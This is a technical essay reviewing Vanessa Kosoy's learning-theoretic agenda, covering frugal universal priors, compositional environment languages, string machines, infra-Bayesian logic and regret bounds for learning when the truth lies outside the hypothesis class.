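Kosoy then proposed assuming instead that each stage of learning reveals enough to avoid the traps in the next. For example, people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. The critic doubted that the world always works this way, and objected to treating algorithms that depend on it as safe. Some learning algorithms pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and then act on it. If such an agent gave a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, it would start a nuclear war in about 5% of its learning periods. Kosoy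 expected a suitable agent to discard that hypothesis before acting on it, but had not worked out how to formalise this. Kosoy also conceded that the assumption about traps might amount to little more than assuming that the agent can learn.

The critic preferred to give up guarantees across a broad class of environments and choose a prior that suits this world. Kosoy objected that an agent with a simple prior can do very badly in a particular world. If it thinks raising its left arm may send it to hell, it will never raise the arm and find out otherwise, much like AIXI with the prior that makes it do nothing. Kosoy also thought a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents succeed in this world. The critic attributed their success to evolution, which tried many priors and selected ones that worked. Both approaches rely on an assumption about this world, which Kosoy would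 build into the class of environments and the critic into the prior.

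## The search for a prior that is simple, rich and tractable

Kosoy's research programme starts from AIXI and tries to repair it. One aim is to find what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior, which would favour simple hypotheses, be rich enough for the real world and still let an agent run efficiently. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues on three grounds that researchers need this new kind of prior. No realistic agent can come close to the best average reward over all computable environments. Limiting the running time of the programs in Solomonoff's prior usually makes an agent computable but still intractable. The priors that efficient agents can already use are too poor to describe the world.

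### Testing the argument

The obstacle in the first step is size more than computability. Suppose each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as one received a step earlier, and the agent receives one bit per step. Rewards after step 100 then make up less than 0.003% of the possible total, so a table listing AIXI's action for every history up to that point would do almost as well as AIXI. Any finite table is computable, but this one has about 10³⁰ entries, and filling it in would require AIXI's own uncomputable calculations.

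Kosoy also gives a more general reason. If an efficient agent learns to act nearly optimally in every environment its prior covers, each of those environments must have an efficient, nearly optimal policy, because the agent itself provides one. Kosoy adds that this usually means the environments are feasible to simulate.

An agent can sometimes act well without being able to simulate its environment. For example, a screen might show bits that take centuries to compute, next to a button that always gives a reward. The agent can press the button without predicting what the screen will show.

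Suppose instead that the agent must choose values for 100 yes-or-no variables and gets a reward if they satisfy 400 conditions, each involving three of the variables. A program can check an answer quickly, but finding one that works is NP-hard in general. If P ≠ NP, no efficient agent can do well in every environment of this kind. Unlike in the password game, the agent can fail even if it knows all the rules in advance.

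This puzzle also supports the second step, because its environment runs so quickly that it would pass any reasonable time limit. For prediction alone, however, a time limit helps in principle. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) starts from Gold's theorem that no algorithm can eventually identify every computable function from its inputs and outputs. If the functions' running time is suitably limited, an algorithm can identify them by trying Turing machines in order until it settles on the smallest correct one. But this search by enumeration may take far too long.

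A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem, because secure generators can be fast. Kearns and Valiant found that even some Boolean formulas and finite automata are hard to predict. So the second step holds for prediction if one-way functions exist. If time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy enough to estimate, Hirahara and Nanashima's learner can predict every efficient source in polynomial time, but an agent would still have to plan.

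The third step is mainly about Markov decision processes, which are environments that a table can describe. At each time step, the agent sees the environment's state and chooses an action. The table gives the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Efficient algorithms can find the best policy from the table, or learn the table by acting, but the time and data they need grow with the number of states.

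That number grows quickly with the number of objects in the world. Twenty objects with ten possible states each give 10²⁰ states. A computer that handled a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to go through the table once, and one more object would multiply that time by ten. An agent learning the table from experience would visit only a tiny fraction of the states.

Some tractable models allow more states by assuming that the environment depends linearly on a fixed list of features. Kosoy objects that all the known tractable priors assume there are no traps and can't express sophisticated models of the world, and that they usually don't give simple hypotheses more weight.

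Only the last of these objections requires a new kind of hypothesis. Giving more weight to tables with shorter descriptions would add a preference for simplicity. The prior Kosoy is looking for would not remove traps either, since its main learning guarantee would also assume there are none.

The fourth step is more a proposal than a conclusion. The earlier steps show that familiar priors fail, but they don't show that a better one exists or that an agent needs a single prior with all these properties. An agent might instead have a prior that suits only its own surroundings, as Kosoy's critic suggested.

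### What the prior must do

Kosoy asks for a family of priors that meets four requirements. It should give higher probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe. It should contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world. For each hypothesis, it should be feasible to find a nearly optimal policy, for example in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description. And if there are no traps, an efficient learning algorithm with a good regret bound should exist.

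Kosoy thinks the learning requirement is probably strictly stronger than the planning requirement. An agent may plan well once it knows the environment, yet have no efficient way of finding out which environment it is in. Fortnow's fixed-key cipher is a similar case, because its rule is easy to use but hard to find.

Richness is the only requirement without a mathematical form. The others would be easy to meet if richness were dropped, because a prior over small, trap-free tables, weighted by description length, already comes close to meeting them. No theorem can establish that a prior is rich enough for the real world. We can only prove that it covers certain structures and then argue that the world has them.

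Kosoy expects those structures to come from composition, which means building large environments out of small parts. AIXI's hypotheses are also built from parts, because programs can call other programs, but nothing in an ordinary programming language keeps the result tractable. A time limit is a separate restriction, and two programs that each meet it may exceed it when combined. Kosoy suggests that this may be why such limits work badly. In a frugal language, every expression would be tractable because of how its parts combine.

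### Independent parts and separate timescales

Kosoy's first candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, relies on two regularities of everyday life. Many processes run side by side without affecting each other, so a person can plan next month's exercise and research more or less separately. Plans also divide into timescales, so someone planning a trip to Paris has to book a hotel now but doesn't yet have to think about the airport escalator.

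The language starts with small tables and has two operations for combining them. One puts independent processes side by side. If the twenty objects above don't interact, the agent can describe them with twenty ten-state tables, or 200 states, instead of one table with 10²⁰ states. As long as the total reward is a weighted sum of the separate rewards, the agent does best overall by following the best policy for each part.

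The other operation runs a fast process inside each state of a slow one. Suppose the fast process is a daily choice between exercising and resting, and the slow process is a person's fitness, which changes from month to month. The fraction of days with exercise over a month acts as a single action in the slow process. An agent can then plan at the slow level using only the set of achievable fractions. In general, this set is a polytope, a shape bounded by flat sides, which helps with efficient optimization. Kosoy sees this as a way to formalize instrumental goals, since exercise becomes worth pursuing for its effect on fitness.

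Because one table can serve many states of the level above, twenty levels with a ten-state table at each also give 10²⁰ states from a description of size 200. Kosoy's sketch gives an algorithm that finds the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. The algorithm requires the rewards at different levels to combine linearly, and the approximation becomes exact only as the timescales grow further apart.

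This language meets the planning requirement better than the other candidates, but its parts hardly interact. By contrast, a cup and the table it stands on are not independent, and neither is much slower than the other. Kosoy lists more operations, regret bounds and efficient learning algorithms as future work.

The language also doesn't describe how the agent's observations relate to the states. A robot, for example, receives camera images rather than a list of objects and their conditions. If the link between images and states could be any efficiently computable function, it could include a cipher, and learning it could be as hard as breaking that cipher. Proving a regret bound for the complete language would therefore require restricting this link too.

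In *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2025) treat decision processes as models of tasks and look for conditions under which learning the parts of a task separately gives the same optimal policy as learning the whole. Such conditions would be useful for a frugal language, but they are not a prior over environments.

### String machines

The second candidate builds hypotheses from automata that pass strings to one another. Suppose a machine has to check whether a string of bits repeats itself every 20 symbols. A single finite automaton needs at least 2²⁰ states, about a million, because it has to remember the last 20 bits. Kosoy instead uses a chain of 20 smaller automata. Each one checks every twentieth symbol from a different starting point and, if those symbols match, passes the whole string to the next. Each needs only about 60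 states, so the chain has about 1,200.

A string machine can also build and run another string machine. It can therefore recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, which no finite automaton can do. The machine reads the string and, for each symbol, adds a small checking machine to a chain, so that the checkers are in reverse order. It then feeds the original string into the chain, and each checker removes one symbol if it matches. If machines could build machines without limit, they could simulate any Turing machine, so the language limits the number of levels.

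In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024) study how the work grows as machines get larger. They prove that if a fixed machine is made of suitable finite-state parts and cannot build other machines, the total input its parts read is at most proportional to the machine's own input. If each part also takes time proportional to what it reads, the machine's running time is at most proportional to its input too.

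A growing chain of parts needs a further condition to keep the total work polynomial. If every part doubles the length of what it receives, a chain of 1,000 parts multiplies the length by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but if only ten parts do, the factor is about 1,000. Çataltepe and Kosoy prove that the work stays polynomial if the number of parts that multiply the length grows only logarithmically and the others add at most a polynomial amount. They hope to apply this result to machines that build other machines.

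It is less clear how much such machines can express. Çataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that machines that don't build others recognise only what finite automata can, and sketch a proof. They expect machines that do build others to recognise only context-free languages, such as the language of nested brackets. That seems doubtful to me, because Kosoy argued in an earlier sketch that machines with one level of building can simulate automata that read several tapes. Given a copy of the input on each tape, such automata can recognise the language of strings like aaabbbccc, with equal numbers of each letter, which is not context-free.

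These results are about running deterministic machines. They don't yet cover probabilistic machines, and they don't cover planning or learning, which both require more than running a string machine efficiently. In the puzzle with 400 conditions, a small automaton can check each condition and pass the answer on unchanged. A chain of 400 automata therefore describes the environment within all the limits above, but planning in that environment is still NP-hard.

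Learning has a similar problem. Known algorithms can learn a finite automaton efficiently if they can test it on any string and get a counterexample whenever their guess is wrong. But the number of queries grows with the number of states, which is what string machines were supposed to avoid. Kosoy would like it to grow with the length of the description instead. A learner with unlimited computing time could achieve this by always guessing the majority answer of the short machines that still fit the data, since each counterexample would eliminate at least half of them. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, Angluin and Kharitonov's hardness results rule out a learner that also runs efficiently in general, because the results cover intersections of finite automata, and a chain of checking automata recognises such an intersection. A tractable version of the language will therefore need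 restrictions on what the parts do together, as well as on how much they write.

### Infra-Bayesian logic

The third candidate builds hypotheses by combining logical statements. In infra-Bayesianism, a belief can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the statement "this coin lands heads at least half the time" corresponds to the set of all distributions that give heads a probability of at least 1/2. Joining two statements with "and" keeps the distributions in both sets, while "or" combines the sets and adds all mixtures of their members. Axioms about the starting state and the effects of actions can then describe an environment, and a prior can give more weight to shorter lists of axioms.

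The full version of this logic doesn't yet have a working definition. Its meanings have to vary continuously, but "and" means taking the intersection of two sets, which can change abruptly. If the sets touch at only one point, moving one slightly away leaves the intersection empty. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a follow-up that Kosoy advised on, tries several mathematical settings to fix this but doesn't find one that works. A simpler version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing what an agent can do.

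It is also unclear whether the logic would be frugal. Kosoy sees hints that its simplest form, without "for all" or "there exists", may be easier to reason in than classical logic, but this is only a conjecture. Kosoy's best guess is that, in the full version, deciding what follows from a set of axioms belongs to a class that includes problems no program can solve.

### Work since 2023

Composition has remained central to Kosoy's plans. Kosoy's 2025 call for researchers, *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, lists "compositional control theory" and string machines among the likely projects. A lack of funding prevented the programme from going ahead.

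*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's funding application for a research group called CORAL, lists compositional learning theory as one of three main areas of work. The theory is meant to explain how learners can use the world's compositional structure to exponentially reduce the data and computing time they need. The application describes this as a goal and doesn't state a theorem.

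Another researcher has received a small grant to build on Kosoy's recent work on frugal compositional languages, according to Manifund's *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*. The researcher is looking for a measure of simplicity that is more informative than Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable and gives no definite order among particular hypotheses. The choice of measure matters for a frugal prior because a language that makes a hypothesis easy to use may also make it long. Achille and Soatto's reusable components instead shorten a hypothesis's description by letting it refer to existing parts.

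### Treating a seed as a password

Kosoy has also considered an approach that needs no new language. A time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior is simple and rich, but Kosoy had rejected it because inference with it is intractable, partly due to pseudorandom generators. However, to predict pseudorandom data, a learner has to find the seed, which is as random and structureless as the password in the password game. Perhaps the prior is suitable after all, and the usual regret bound is too strict a requirement.

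The conjecture is that an efficient learner can achieve a good regret bound with this prior if the bound is allowed to grow exponentially with the amount of structureless information in a hypothesis. For a 20-bit seed, the bound would allow a regret of around a million, up to other factors, which is enough for a learner that tries every seed. For a 256-bit seed, it would allow about 10⁷⁷, so it would guarantee nothing on any amount of data that people could collect. The generator's code counts as structure and could add only a polynomial amount to the bound.

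The exponential allowance wouldn't apply to a generator that picks its seed by tossing coins, because the program that tosses the coins and runs the generator is short and fast and doesn't store a seed. Yet no efficient learner can match the forecasts that follow from the program's probabilities. Kosoy therefore measures a hypothesis's complexity by how hard it is to calculate those forecasts rather than how hard it is to produce samples, which makes this hypothesis extremely complex.

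The conjecture isn't yet precise because it needs a time-limited version of sophistication, the measure that separates a hypothesis's structure from its random details, and Kosoy leaves this version undefined. Whether the conjecture is true could depend on the definition. For example, a deep string built into a fast program has structure for someone with unlimited time but may look random to anyone with limited time.

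An exponential allowance could also be too loose. Suppose the data repeat a table of 1,000 random bits. The table is as structureless as a seed, so the bound would allow a regret of up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but an efficient learner can copy the table after seeing it once. Much of what people know, such as names and telephone numbers, is similarly arbitrary and easy to learn by observation. A useful bound would have to distinguish random information that appears directly in the data from random information that must be inferred, such as a seed.

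Kosoy's evidence that pseudorandomness may be the only obstacle comes from results linking one-way functions to time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. These results concern only the average case, whereas a regret bound has to hold for every hypothesis in the prior, and Kosoy concedes that this makes the evidence much weaker.

The inference has another gap, because those results describe what would be possible if one-way functions didn't exist. The conjecture has to hold if they do exist, in which case it implies that every simple source that defeats efficient learners does so by hiding structureless information. Even if prediction would be easy without cryptography, such hidden information may not cause all the difficulty when cryptography exists.

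### Deep learning as a route to the prior

Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train the transformers behind most language models, already use a frugal universal prior that nobody has written down. If so, researchers could find it by working out which patterns trained networks favour and why they generalise to new data. Çataltepe and Kosoy make the related point that if a learning program handles an environment that an automaton would need exponentially many states to represent, it can't be storing them all and must be using some more compact structure.

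*Proof idea* proposes that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with limited resources. The learner would start with equal weight on all settings of the network's parameters, and short programs would get more total weight because more settings implement them. *From SLT to AIT* later developed this early sketch of the argument.

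Even if this is right, it doesn't make the prior tractable. An ideal Bayesian learner considers every setting of the parameters, which no computer can do for a large network. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can match the ideal learner's forecasts on every source. Actual training adjusts one setting step by step and may never reach some good ones, such as those that contain the key to a cipher. An explanation of why deep learning works efficiently would have to include the training procedure as well as the network.

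The practical success of deep learning is better evidence that something like a frugal prior exists than any of the three languages has provided so far. It shows that efficient learners can find a great deal of structure in real data. For proofs about safety, Kosoy also wants a regret bound over a rich class of environments, and deep learning's success doesn't show that these learners have one.

Kosoy does not make deep learning theory a priority because academic researchers already give it a lot of attention and a breakthrough might make AI systems much more capable. Kosoy thinks researchers who are well placed to work on it can reasonably do so if they are disciplined enough to withhold dangerous results. Kosoy acknowledges that the worry about capabilities may also apply to other parts of the programme. It applies to compositional learning theory, since Kosoy says in a funding application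 that the theory might lead to new algorithms that compete with deep learning.

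## Learning when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class

Even with a perfect frugal prior, an efficient learner can only use hypotheses that take less computation to run than the learner itself. If the true source of the data takes more, no hypothesis in the learner's class is true, and learning theorists call the problem nonrealizable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats nonrealizability as a second consequence of limited computing power and lists several ways to deal with it.

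### Why the class leaves out the world

A mixture has to run its members, so it takes longer than any one of them. Kosoy says on the AI safety research podcast AXRP that an agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". The same limit excludes other agents of equal ability. Suppose Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation. Alice's simulation of Bob has to include Bob's simulation of Alice, which has to include another simulation of Bob, and so on forever.

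More computing power doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis class contains the truth. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so a world with two AIXIs is outside the class either considers. The difficulty of giving each agent a prior that includes the others' actual behaviour is called the grain-of-truth problem.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proposed a solution that uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. In the definition Kusum (2026) gives in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, each question is whether a given program, after a given history, outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability exactly equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

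The exception prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random.

This also avoids Putnam's argument. With a reflective oracle, some class of hypotheses contains a predictor that is optimal for that class, and a program with access to the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts. Another program can still be designed to output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. But the predictor's regret against that program is bounded, so the program will almost certainly stop producing less likely bits at some point. From then on, the forecast is exactly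 1/2 and the program's output is random.

No reflective oracle is computable, though some are limit computable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises another objection, that there are many reflective oracles and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. Someone would have had to coordinate their designs in advance.

### How Bayesian updating can settle on a bad hypothesis

A learner may not need the truth in its hypothesis class if some hypothesis in the class leads to good decisions, but Bayesian updating doesn't always favour that hypothesis.

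Suppose each bit is a 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the learner earns a dollar for each bit it guesses correctly. Its class contains two hypotheses, A and B, with equal weight. The probability of a 1 is 0.99 under A and 0.4 under B. Both are wrong, but a learner that believes A guesses 1 and is right 60% of the time, while one that believes B guesses 0 and is right 40%.

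After 100 bits, sixty of them 1s, the odds are about 3 × 10⁴⁷ to 1 in favour of B. The learner guesses 0 from then on, growing more confident in B as data accumulate, and earns about $400 on the next thousand bits instead of the $600 it would earn by guessing 1.

The reason is that A incurs 6.6 bits of log loss on each 0 and B only 0.7. Bayesian updating favours the hypothesis with the lowest log loss. If the truth were in the class, updating would eventually favour it and it would also lead to the best guesses, but when the truth is missing, the favoured hypothesis may lead to bad ones. The two-line bound still holds, so the mixture's log loss is at most one bit more than B's, but this doesn't limit the loss in dollars.

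The learner's beliefs may also never converge. Suppose the coin is fair, and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are about 10⁹⁵ to 1 for one hypothesis or the other. The learner is then almost certain that a fair coin is heavily biased, and it may later become equally certain of the opposite bias.

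### Competing with the best hypothesis in the class

Agnostic learning only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, on whatever loss matters for the task, without assuming that any hypothesis is true. In the example with A and B, the learner could weight the hypotheses by their wrong guesses instead of their log loss, and follow one of them at random according to the weights. With a suitable weighting, the learner's expected number of wrong guesses over T rounds exceeds that of the best of N hypotheses by at most √(T ln N / 2), which is about 19 for two hypotheses and 1,000 rounds. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the bits.

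Forecasting and classification already have a mature theory of learning when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class, which includes the bounds for mixtures. A forecaster whose class leaves out the truth may be unreliable, but it can still be optimal relative to that class. Limited computing power therefore doesn't require new foundations for these tasks, although finding the best hypothesis may still take too long.

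Agents are harder because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. One kind of agnostic guarantee for agents has the form

regret ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + c × d × T,

where d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis and c is a constant. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a theorem of this form by Andrea Zanette and colleagues, for agents that estimate the value of actions without modelling the environment. If c × d is 0.01, the bound allows a regret of more than 10,000 over a million steps, however well the agent learns.

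In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that such theorems typically need a hypothesis that is accurate in every state. Realistic approximations often work only in some regions. For example, a street map might be accurate in the city centre and useless in the suburbs. A driver who never leaves the centre loses nothing by using it, but the errors in the suburbs still make d large.

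Another approach lets an adversary change the environment between episodes and measures the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that, in some environments, this regret must grow exponentially with episode length. An agent therefore needs a weaker standard than a forecaster does.

### Hypotheses about part of the data

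A learner can also use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Kosoy's example in the AXRP interview is a sequence in which every second bit is 0 and the others may follow no computable rule. If each hypothesis must give a computable probability for every bit, all of them may be false, even though the rule for half the bits is obvious.

A forecasting mixture can handle this with a small change. Each hypothesis may forecast at some positions and not at others. Where it makes no forecast, the learner treats it as agreeing with the mixture, so its weight stays the same. At each position, the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the available forecasts, or 1/2 if there are none.

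The two-line bound then applies to each hypothesis at the positions where it makes forecasts. If "the even-numbered bits are 0" has weight 1/8, the learner loses at most three bits in total on the even-numbered bits, whatever the odd-numbered ones are. The learner is computable if one program can list the hypotheses and calculate their forecasts.

Whether Solomonoff's predictor can do this unchanged is a harder question. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. It proves that Solomonoff's predictor, when normalised so that its probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one, eventually assigns probability close to one to the correct value of each even-numbered bit.

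The theorem covers any computable rule that sometimes predicts the next bit and is always right when it does. One application is learning to recognise handwritten characters from labelled images. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable distribution generates the images.

Without normalisation, Solomonoff's prior M can fail because it assigns some probability to the data ending. Lattimore and colleagues start with an empty string and a number n. Whenever M assigns one of the two possible continuations a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, they add the opposite bit. Each addition uses up at least 2⁻ⁿ of M's probability, so the process must stop. At that point M assigns each continuation at most 2⁻ⁿ. But M assigns the string itself a probability of at least about 1/n², because a short program containing n can generate it. If n is 30, ignoring constant factors, the probability under M that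 the string continues is less than two in a million. By using such strings for the odd-numbered bits, they can repeatedly make M assign a substantial probability to the data ending.

Their positive result relied on an unpublished theorem by other mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that they could not find a public proof. They give a different proof that covers a slightly narrower class of rules and also shows how fast the predictor learns.

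Learning can be slow. If a k-bit program generates the whole sequence, the predictor's errors add up to at most about 0.69k, where the error on a bit is the probability given to the wrong value. For repeated bits in an otherwise arbitrary sequence, the total error can be infinite, although it grows very slowly and the sum of the squared errors stays finite. The known bound on that sum is exponential in the length of the rule and exceeds 10³⁰ for a 50-bit rule.

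Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much better bound for classification. If the correct classifier runs within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors is at most polynomial in the classifier's length. One of their examples is telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is fairly simple but a realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex. They also note that even the sum of unsquared errors stays bounded if the predictor uses a version of Solomonoff's prior that separates the inputs from the labels it has to predict.

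Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalised predictor can learn probabilistic rules, such as "each even-numbered bit repeats the previous one 70% of the time". Kusum proves that the optimal predictor with a reflective oracle can. The proof compares this predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The oracle makes those forecasts computable, so this hypothesis belongs to the class, and the predictor's regret against it is bounded. The proof doesn't work for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor, for which the question is still open.

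The modified mixture uses the same idea, because treating a hypothesis as agreeing with the mixture amounts to copying the mixture's forecasts. It can learn random rules too. The unproved result for random rules therefore concerns Solomonoff's particular predictor, and other learners can already learn these rules. The same is true of the problem of extending the 2011 theorem to versions of Solomonoff's prior with limited time or memory, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also lists.

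Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give only a range, such as a probability between 0.3 and 0.45 for the next bit. If a 50-bit program describes the range at every step, the expected number of forecasts that fall more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 1,700, ignoring a constant. This holds for every source whose probabilities stay within the range, whether or not the source is computable.

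### Guaranteeing the worst case over a set

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, uses such partial descriptions for agents. Appel and Kosoy define an imprecise belief as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The expected value of a quantity f under a set Ψ is the lowest expected value that any member gives it:

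E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all μ in Ψ.

A hypothesis M assigns a set M(a) to each action a. The agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected reward.

The hypothesis that all even-numbered bits are 0 corresponds to the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to a 0 at each even position, with no restriction on the odd positions. Suppose a correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0 and passing earns 0.6. At even positions, guessing 0 guarantees a reward of 1. At odd positions, either guess could be wrong every time, so the agent passes and gets 0.6. Under this hypothesis, the agent is therefore guaranteed an average of 0.8 per bit, or 800 over 1,000 bits, even if the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable.

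Regret is this guaranteed total minus the agent's expected reward in the worst environment consistent with the hypothesis. In such an environment, the distribution may be a different member of the set in every round and may depend on the agent's earlier actions. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If all the bits are 0 and the class also contains that hypothesis, an agent with low regret must earn nearly 1 per bit.

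An ordinary forecaster could also do well in this game, because the guesses don't affect the bits. Sets become more useful when the environment responds to the agent. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people's behaviour may depend on their past encounters with the robot in ways that nobody can model. A hypothesis can give probabilities for how the objects move and only a set of possibilities for what the people do.

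#### Updating a set

Updating each distribution in a set separately can make an agent abandon its own best plan. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays a dollar if a ball drawn at random is red or yellow, and another pays a dollar if it is blue or yellow. The first bet guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning, because all 60 might be blue. The second gives a chance of exactly 2/3, so the agent chooses it.

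Someone then looks at the ball and says it isn't yellow. After the agent updates each distribution separately, the probability of red is at least 1/3, but the probability of blue could be 0. The agent would now switch to the first bet if it could. But yellow pays under both bets, so planning to switch is no better than choosing the first bet from the start.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by recording what the agent would have won in the cases that the observation ruled out. In the rule described by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each distribution keeps its original probabilities for the remaining cases, plus an offset equal to the expected reward from the excluded ones. Here the offset is the probability of yellow. The second bet is still worth 2/3 under every distribution, and the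 first is worth only 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the bets.

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind, for small problems whose environment has no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an uncertain environment. It also did well in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Kosoy regards such puzzles as a case of nonrealizability, since an agent can't fully model something that predicts it.

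#### The 2025 regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for agents that learn which sets are true. Their method has two parts, one that estimates what each action will lead to and one that chooses actions.

The estimator works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the hypothesis's set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who kept winning would end up with more than this total, so the forecasts must eventually come close to fitting every true hypothesis. For N hypotheses, the total squared error is at most ln(2N/δ), except with probability δ. For 2⁵⁰ hypotheses and δ = 1%, this bound is about 40.

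This isn't enough to guarantee good decisions. Suppose a true hypothesis puts an action's reward at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. The market therefore has one more bettor, who makes money whenever the market overestimates the reward.

The other part of the method chooses actions that either earn nearly the guaranteed reward or help tell the hypotheses apart. Any method's success at this depends on a number called the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent may have to give up when the remaining hypotheses closely resemble its current beliefs. Appel and Kosoy show that if the estimates are good enough, this number determines whether regret can grow like T raised to a power below 1.

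One of their results concerns environments in which a table gives a set of possible outcomes for each state and action. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret is at most about

H × √(S³ × A × T),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With ten states, five actions and ten steps, the new bound is about 0.7 per episode after a million episodes and 0.02 after a billion, on a scale where an episode pays about 1. In a second setting, where the outcomes depend linearly on unknown parameters, the regret also grows like √T, and the dependence on the number of parameters falls from quadratic to linear.

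These bounds show that an agent can learn without a true description of the whole environment, but it still needs a hypothesis that is true and specific enough to be useful. For example, "People may do anything" is true, but a robot that relies on it can guarantee very little. The tabular result also assumes that each episode starts afresh, which rules out traps that last beyond an episode.

Appel and Kosoy also don't solve the computational problem that puts the truth outside the hypothesis class. Their algorithm isn't efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √T in the tabular case.

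Agents' limited computing power is a strong reason to want some theory of nonrealizable learning, but it doesn't favor infra-Bayesianism over other theories. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents the agnostic approach as compatible with infra-Bayesianism and shows how to express agnostic regret bounds in infra-Bayesian terms. The more specific argument for infra-Bayesianism is that it can handle environments that predict the agent, and Kosoy doesn't see how to get the same results from the alternatives.

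### Learning about computations by running programs

Kosoy's metacognitive agents have another way to deal with a world that takes a lot of computation to predict. Besides acting and observing, they can run any program and see its output, which lets them learn about computations as well as their surroundings.

The hypothesis "the world behaves like program P" can be short even if P takes far too long to run. If the world is computable, some such hypothesis is exactly true, so the class again contains the truth. The agent is then uncertain about what P will output. The outputs of all programs together are uncomputable, so the agent still needs partial hypotheses about them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests using infra-Bayesian sets for this.

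Suppose a screen shows the last digit of 1 + 2 + … + n for each n in turn, and the agent soon finds a program that adds up the numbers one by one. Forecasting the billionth digit this way takes about a billion additions. In its spare time, the agent can compare this program with one that calculates n(n + 1)/2. If they agree on many values of n, the agent can switch to the faster program without observing the screen any further.

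An agent can reduce its uncertainty about computations more easily than its uncertainty about the world, because running a program rarely causes irreversible harm and so the agent can safely learn from its mistakes. Kosoy hopes that what the agent learns this way will help it approximate the best plan under its prior over worlds, which is otherwise intractable. The agent may also learn facts about its own prior, which it could use to improve how it learns.

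Kosoy suggests starting with finite automata as hypotheses about computations, because efficient methods can learn them from tests and counterexamples. The agent can carry out a test by running a program. It must find counterexamples itself, which it can do by checking its current guess on randomly chosen programs. It can also use the guess to answer questions as they come up and treat each mistake as a counterexample.

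This programme follows more directly from computational limits than infra-Bayesianism does. An agent with unlimited computing time could run any program that halts and would have nothing to learn about its output. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* offers starting points for research on the programme but no regret bound. Running programs also can't remove every obstacle. If a secure generator produces the data, an agent that knows the generator's code may still have to search through 2²⁵⁶ seeds. The approach helps only where shortcuts exist and the agent can find them. It is also unclear whether an agent needs explicit hypotheses about programs, since an ordinary learner might learn the formula for the last digit from examples that the slow program generated.

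## Whether general learning requires competing with every computable hypothesis

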